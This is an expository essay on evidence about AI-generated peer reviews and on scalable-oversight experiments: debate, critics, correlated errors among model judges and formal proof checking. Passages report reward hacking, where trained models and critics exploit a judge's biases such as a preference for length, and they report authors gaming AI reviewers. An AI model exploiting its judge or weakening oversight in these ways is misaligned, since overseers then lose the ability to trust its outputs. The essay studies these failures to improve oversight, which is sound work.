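AAAI asked authors and committee members to rate their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' largest leads were for identifying technical errors (by 0.67) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated them worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

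Committee members also answered questions about the AI review alone. About 47% agreed that it found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

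The survey was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 forms about AI reviews, or one for every 40 papers. Respondents also knew which review was the AI's. Some may have been impressed because they expected little, and others may have rated it lower because they object to AI in peer review.

The overall comparison also mixes ratings from authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rated every review one point lower than committee members did, AI reviews would come out 0.37 points ahead even if both groups thought the two kinds equally good. This imbalance can't fully explain the AI reviews' lead, because authors themselves rated the AI reviews higher, and by a wider margin than committee members did. Authors also rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their own papers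 were accepted or rejected, so the preference wasn't limited to disappointed authors.

Even a perfectly representative survey would have measured preferences rather than accuracy. Authors can usually tell when a reviewer has misread their paper, but they would struggle to notice a serious flaw that every reviewer missed, because they missed it too.

### Planted flaws

To measure accuracy more directly, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 insert flaws into 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions with one flaw each. They compared reviews from the full system with reviews from a single prompt that asked for a review. A model judge decided whether each review explicitly identified the planted flaw.

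| Kind of flaw | Number | Caught by single prompt | Caught by full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system missed 36% of flaws. Its miss rate was highest for significance, where the written comments were also most critical. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of those flaws by itself, but the model left some of them out of its final review, so part of the weakness was in choosing which flaws to report.

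The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. A review gets credit for naming the planted flaw and loses nothing for mistaken complaints. This favours long reviews, and AI reviews can be much longer than human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's reviews of papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the largest AI conferences, contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in human reviews. GPT-5 covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another human did, but only about as many once the researchers adjusted for the number of points.

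It is also hard to say whether 64% is good, because Biswas and colleagues did not report how many of the planted flaws human reviewers would catch. GPT-5's training data may have included the original versions of some of the papers, which would have made the changes easier to spot.

### Checking the criticisms one by one

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of what the AAAI survey lacks. Forty-five scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three models, which could also read the supplementary files and any code. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the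 best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. In the last column, GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of that reviewer, and the other two were about level.

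The last column probably makes the models look better than they are. Their instructions allowed at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine. A person limited to five would probably leave out the typos too. The AAAI system had no such limit, which may be why people complained that it dwelt on minor issues.

The scientists' verdicts were not very reliable either. When two of them assessed the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. But both called most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and their kappa, which adjusts for this, was only 0.28. Averages over hundreds of criticisms can still show a real difference between reviewers, but a single verdict that a criticism is wrong may itself be mistaken.

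Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The models lost track of material spread across long papers and many files, a technical problem that newer models may handle better. They also had a limited grasp of the methodological conventions of particular subfields. Collins would expect this second weakness, since a community's conventions are a typical case of collective tacit knowledge.

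One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms a given human reviewer had made, and a second human raised about 26%. Liang, Zhang and colleagues had found similarly close figures for GPT-4. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing any human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. One AI reviewer therefore seems to add about as much variety to a human panel as another person would.

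Adding several AI reviews is less useful because the second will mostly repeat the first. When Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, 21% of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. That sevenfold difference is somewhat misleading because it depends on the length of the lists. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match in only 11%. Relative to those maximums, two models still overlapped about three times as much as two humans did.

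### How often two human committees agree

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, has twice tested the consistency of its peer review by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first test, which the conference's programme chairs ran in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a paper had a second committee.

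The 2021 committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions would have produced 35% disagreement, so their kappa was about 0.35. About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The 2014 results were similar.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. Most accepted papers at these conferences get a poster, while a few get a talk (an "oral") or a lesser distinction called a spotlight. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A committee was barely more likely to accept papers the other had chosen for talks or spotlights than papers the other had accepted only as posters (52% versus 49%, calculated from the published counts).

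### Posters and talks at ICLR 2026

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked three models to rate 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The sample had 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks, with the three groups matched by topic. The models could not search the web. The table shows the median rating for each group.

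| Who rated the papers | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably distinguished posters from talks. Human ratings separated all three groups.

The human reviewers have an advantage partly because the conference used their ratings to decide which papers got talks. The human figure is also an average over several reviewers, while each model rated a paper only once. A fairer test would check whether new human reviewers could tell the posters from the talks, and the NeurIPS results suggest that they would struggle.

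The models' success with rejected papers may be exaggerated too. The researchers had to remove information about the decision from the files, which suggests that the models read versions posted after the conference had decided. By then, accepted papers could have been revised to address the reviewers' complaints. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 50 ICLR papers as the reviewers had seen them. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, about the same as the 0.59 between the two NeurIPS committees' averages. But two less capable models showed no significant correlation, and Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of only 0.15 for their AI reviewers. Because results vary this much, a conference would have to test the exact system it planned to use.

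GPT-5 also scored the papers much too high. Its average score for the 50 papers was 6.8, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers. Its scores could help rank papers, but a conference that applied its usual cutoff to them would accept far too many.

### A randomised trial of advice to reviewers

At ICLR 2025, a model advised reviewers on their reviews, but the reviewers judged the papers themselves and could ignore the advice. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for private feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones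 and a fifth formatted the result.

In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The feedback pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The comparison is slightly uneven because the system skipped reviews that were already good. When those are included, reviewers still revised at least 22% of the reviews selected for feedback, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

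It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the team had chosen reviews where the reviewers had adopted most of the advice, so the figure doesn't describe a typical review in the trial. The researchers were also judging clarity and usefulness, so they could have preferred a review whose criticisms were wrong.

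The effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been selected for feedback. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The system rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because the team allowed this only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. So the trial is good evidence that a model can get reviewers to express their criticisms better, but it provides little evidence on whether a model can correct their judgment.

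### What conferences allow

Fichtl and colleagues surveyed the rules on reviewers' use of AI at 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026. About half of the conferences allowed some use, 21% banned it and 27% had no policy. Among the journals, 58% banned it and 38% allowed some use. Only two venues, AAAI and a medical imaging journal, ran AI reviewing themselves.

Confidentiality is a common reason for restricting reviewers' use of AI, since a reviewer who pastes a paper into a public chatbot discloses unpublished work. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, written for a computer architecture conference, forbid any AI help with reviews for this reason. NeurIPS forbids sharing submissions with models it has not approved. AAAI lets its human reviewers use tools to improve the wording of a review but not to generate its content. It also commissioned its own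 AI reviews, but it controlled the system, had an agreement that OpenAI would not keep the papers, and labelled the AI reviews.

Other venues try to separate AI assistance from the reviewer's own judgment. The quantum information conference QIP, in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, allows AI assistance if reviewers disclose it, check it and still assess the paper themselves. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to also submit their original, self-written assessment, so that the organisers can compare the two.

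In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML offered a choice between two policies on reviewers' use of language models. One banned them, while the other let reviewers ask a model to explain a paper or polish their prose, but not to list the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025) that opinion was too divided for a single rule. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and 30% the permissive policy.

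Some reviewers who had agreed to the ban broke it. The organisers put hidden marks in the submitted files that would leave traces in a review written by a model. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, violated the ban. The hidden marks catch only careless copying, so the true number was probably higher.

Unlabelled AI reviewing is already common where the rules are looser. Baumann and colleagues used labels from a detection company that classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ICLR and NeurIPS reviews from before and after language models became widely available. Reviews became longer and more fluent, with more summary and less attention to originality. Other things also changed over those years, but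 the pattern was stronger in reviews that appeared to be AI-assisted. AAAI's participants thought the AI judged originality badly, so reviewers who rely on a model may be neglecting the part of the job where they are most needed.

### The case against automation

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not write paper reviews. They accept that human reviewers are inconsistent, but point out that different people's mistakes partly cancel out in a committee, while similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

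Extra reviewers add less when they share the same mistakes. If *k* reviewers make errors of the same typical size, and any two reviewers' errors correlate at *ρ*, they are worth as much as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. Three reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth only one and a half independent ones. The scores of Baumann's AI reviewers correlated with one another at 0.49. Some of that agreement may reflect the papers' real merits, but much of it may not, since the same scores correlated with human scores at only 0.15.

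They also examined ICLR papers that had received both AI-generated and human reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Both kinds of score were used in the decisions. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, so the gap overstates the difference between a single human reviewer and a single AI one.

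Their other main worry is that authors will tailor their papers to AI reviewers. They had models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without running any new experiments, which raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. This is about half the gap between GPT-5's average scores for accepted and rejected papers in the study by Fichtl and colleagues. Some of the increase may reflect clearer writing, which is a real improvement. But the rewrites mostly added cautious and emphatic words, and most of the more substantial changes were interpretations that the results did not support. The rewritten papers also became more alike. Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly, which most conferences forbid.

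Human reviewers respond to polish too, but authors don't know who will review their paper, and reviewers' tastes may differ. If a conference uses the same model for every paper, authors can test their drafts on it before submitting and revise them to get a better review. AAAI reduces this risk by not giving scores that authors could try to raise, but a flattering review could still influence the people who decide which papers to accept.

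These objections are much stronger against replacing a panel of reviewers than against adding one labelled AI review to it. They also do not rule out using models earlier in the process. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article in the journal *Management Science*, proposes a trained model as a structured frontline reviewer, to help journals cope with the extra papers that AI has helped authors produce.

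Two experiments from 2026 are better designed than the AAAI survey. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without a model, with open-ended access to one, or with structured guidance on using it. Senior researchers assess the reviews without knowing how they were produced. At EMNLP, a conference on language processing, authors see AI reviews only after they have answered the human ones, and the AI reviews don't affect the decision. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) says the study will compare the reviews' usefulness and factual accuracy.

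## Experiments in overseeing work the judge could not produce

Trials in peer review rarely show whether a criticism was right, because new papers have no answer key. Researchers who study oversight avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, which they hide from the judge. They can then measure how often a judge who couldn't have answered alone reaches the right answer, and which kinds of help make a difference.

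### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can't rely on their own opinion of the subject, so they need other evidence. Goldman lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of them, their interests, and their track records.

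Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published cancer drug research in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Arguments are harder for a novice to use, because most of an expert's premises are "esoteric", meaning that only other experts can tell whether they are true. Anyone can check an "exoteric" statement, and a statement can change from esoteric to exoteric. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can judge experts' track records by checking such predictions, and Goldman thinks track records may be their best evidence. A novice can also notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman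 treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though an inconclusive one, since a well-coached witness can also answer quickly and smoothly.

Goldman's novice assesses the experts rather than the issue. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, agrees that it is "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle the issue themselves, because they lack the experts' training. Scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising work that the supervisor could not produce or fully check unaided, tries to make direct judgment of the issue more promising by giving the judge help.

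In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge compares their objections and replies and picks one answer. With written critiques, one model does the work and another looks for faults in it. Task splitting divides a question that needs expertise into parts until some are simple enough for the judge to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict people's preferences help train more capable models by giving them feedback. None of these methods comes with a track record, so whoever uses the judge has to collect one separately.

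### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Testing such help requires somebody who knows the answers. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts use a model to try to match the performance of a more expert group, whose answers are used to score theirs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to papers by Cotra (2021) and Bowman and colleagues (2022).

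The best-known debate experiments make the debaters experts simply by letting them read a short story. The judge sees only a question about the story and two possible answers. Early versions with one or two turns of argument did not significantly help the judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports better results with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. When AI systems did the arguing, debate had no advantage (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy), partly because the models of 2023 were bad at defending a wrong answer.

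In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser with an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

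The team also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. In these debates, the truth was easier to defend than a falsehood, and its advantage grew with the debaters' skill.

That advantage may depend on the stories. Debaters could quote from the text, and a program marked each quotation that matched it exactly, so the judge could trust that the words were in the story without seeing the page. A physicist arguing about an unknown noise source has nothing comparable to quote. The judges also lacked information rather than ability, since any of them could have read the story and answered the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,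 2026) cites later work which found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering directly when the debaters had no private information.

### Debates about science

Carro's team tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each with three turns of at most 100 words. Neither had a text hidden from the judges to quote from. The human judges were not specialists, and the team arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

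Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues see this as support for debate as a way to oversee AI. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a group that starts at 41% would climb to about 50% if everybody tossed a coin after reading the debate. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct judges out of 92, which gives the final score a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges may have ended up no better than guessing. Groups did somewhat better, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

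Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models started with far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges, which left them less room to improve. They still did much better than the humans at the end, although the paper's title makes the human judges sound superior.

When several similar model judges discussed a case, lone judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than lone judges with the wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges with the right answer reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Because discussion can lead judges to abandon correct verdicts, anyone running a panel should record each judge's verdict before the discussion starts.

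Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how far an overseer can fall behind the system it oversees. They had models of different ability play against each other in four oversight games, including debate, and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. For an overseer 400 points below the system it oversees (in chess, the stronger player would expect to take about 91% of the points), they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, which is too low to rely on as a safeguard. The estimates for the other three games were between 9% and 14%, and all four rates fell further for stronger systems. The estimates allow for a chain of intermediate overseers that all have to succeed, so they can't be compared directly with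 one judge's accuracy.

### When the author learns to please the judge

In all these experiments, the debaters had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Authors can learn a model reviewer's weaknesses if they can test their drafts on it, and a model can learn a judge's weaknesses by training on its scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model scores another model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the trained model tends to learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

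Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the training. When the judge worked alone, the scores it gave kept rising while the share of correct answers began to fall.

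In the other version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique of each solution before the judge decided. If the author's reward was *r*, the critic's was 1 − *r*, so the critic gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. Adding the critic raised the author's best accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with the answer key. Accuracy also did not collapse afterwards, which is more useful than the small gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

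The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stopped critics from explaining subtle faults properly. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the author's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues found that, without any training, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A conference that added a critic to its model reviewer would also need to measure the critic's false alarms.

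### What a second judge adds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and a judge misses 20% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The judge approves 20 flawed papers and 810 sound ones, so 2.4% of the approved papers are flawed. It flags 80 flawed papers and 90 sound ones, so 47% of the flagged papers are flawed.

A second judge with the same error rates can help if papers are approved only when both judges approve them. If their errors are independent, the second judge catches 80% of the flawed papers the first one missed. Only 4 flawed papers then get through, along with 729 sound ones, and the flawed share of approved papers falls to about 0.5%. If the two judges make identical errors, the same papers are approved at a higher cost.

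Real pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the judges' miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and their misses correlate at *ρ*, the share of flawed papers that both approve is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With miss rates of 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. The table assumes that the judges' false alarms are correlated to the same degree.

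| Judges | Flawed papers approved | Papers flagged | Flawed share of approved papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20 | 170 | 2.4% |
| Two, independent errors | 4 | 267 | 0.5% |
| Two, correlation 0.26 | 8 | 242 | 1.1% |
| Two, correlation 0.36 | 10 | 232 | 1.3% |
| Two, identical errors | 20 | 170 | 2.4% |

Goldman argued that a second human expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, counting them adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. In the example, a second approval multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 4.5 if the errors are independent and by 1.9 if they correlate at 0.36, but leaves the odds unchanged if the errors are identical.

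In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle isn't always true. For instance, a large following might be a good sign if people choose carefully whom to follow. This argument is weaker for model judges, which agree partly because they learned from much the same text and did not choose it.

### How alike models' mistakes are

The two correlations in the table come from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 models judge the same short claims. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim only slightly more often (9.8% of the time, against 8.9% for pairs from different families). With another type of probe, pairs from different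 families did so slightly more often (8.9% against 8.4%).

The formula shows why using a second judge from a different model family helps so little. In the worked example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 catches fewer than two additional flawed papers per thousand. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second judge that misses 10% of flawed papers instead of 20% catches more than three. A laboratory should therefore choose its second judge by testing its miss rate, and treat having a different developer as a smaller advantage.

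Larger panels have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

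The corresponding figure for people was 5.8 independent judges, but the comparison favours people because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 of them. Kohli deliberately included many items on which those 100 people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

Legal questions have more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which model is right.

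Estimates based on pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a large panel fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs had predicted a little over 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems might have faulty answer keys. If the keys are right, though, no vote among these models could score above 94.8%.

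The problem does not seem to be fading as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although there was no public sign of a connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors became more similar as capability rose. Strong models' errors may overlap partly because the questions they still miss have the most tempting wrong answers.

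Goel and colleagues found that judges also scored a model more generously the more its mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B ranked a smaller Qwen model above Llama-3.1-70B, judging 71% of the smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, which is clear even without knowing which claim is true. If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error. The method gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses every case where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. Laboratories would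 most like to find these errors because they look the same as agreement on the truth.

### What a proof checker can take over

Mathematicians can sometimes check a proof without relying on a judge's opinion. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This is an extreme form of task splitting, in which every step is small enough for a simple program to accept or reject.

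The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second without sleep would take more than six months. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four conditions:

- the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct;
- the code compiles;
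- what the code proves is that exact statement;
- the proof is valid.

Computers handled the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs compared the theorem with the official statement, and several independently written checkers went through the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people use more than one checker in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from another. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, so Breitner built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Number theorists who doubted Claude's or Alpöge's judgment did not have to rely on it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to run checks on the proof, but this matters little because other people can repeat the checks with the published scripts.

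The first condition still needed people. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a statement can go wrong. It gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

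Authors can also formalise something other than their main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

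For newer or more elaborate subjects, checking a theorem's formal statement is itself a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

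Even a correct proof of the right statement can leave experts with a lot to do. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, produced a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof within two days. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they could fully explain why in ordinary mathematical language, and they need that explanation to judge which of the proof's ideas will be useful elsewhere. A checker also cannot determine which definitions and results are worth formalising. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort, but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

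Automated checks can replace judgment when someone can specify exactly what the work must achieve and a program can test whether it does. Software tests do this for the cases they cover. In a paper about a detector, a program can check the arithmetic in the noise budget, but no program can confirm that the list of noise sources is complete.

### Dividing the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. The experiments can still help in deciding how to divide the work, because they show where an extra hour of a practitioner's time would find the most errors.

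Practitioners should write the specification and leave much of the checking against it to models. Models match experts best when they apply criteria that experts wrote. For the detector paper, a gravitational-wave physicist would decide which noise sources the budget must include and what sensitivity would make the instrument worth building. A model could check the calculations and look for each required source in the budget. A critic with a word limit could then argue that something is missing, and the authors could answer. The model could settle a dispute over a calculation or a quotation, but the physicist would have to decide whether a new kind of noise would be tedious to deal with or fatal to the design.

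In the worked example, the practitioners' remaining time seems better spent on papers flagged by a second model judge than on a random sample of the papers the first judge approved. The first judge would give them 170 flagged papers to read. A second judge whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.36 would add 62 papers, 10 of them flawed. That is about one flawed paper in every six, compared with one in 41 in the random sample. The second judge is well worth having, even though it falls far short of an independent one.

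But practitioners who read only flagged papers would never see the 10 flawed ones that both models approved. They also need to read a random sample of approved papers, without knowing the models' verdicts. Only about one in 77 of those papers would be flawed, so a sample of 80 would typically turn up just one flawed paper. A journal would need several hundred readings to get even a rough estimate of what its judges miss. AAAI's AI reviewer cost less than a dollar per paper, so most of the expense of using such a system safely may come from these readings.
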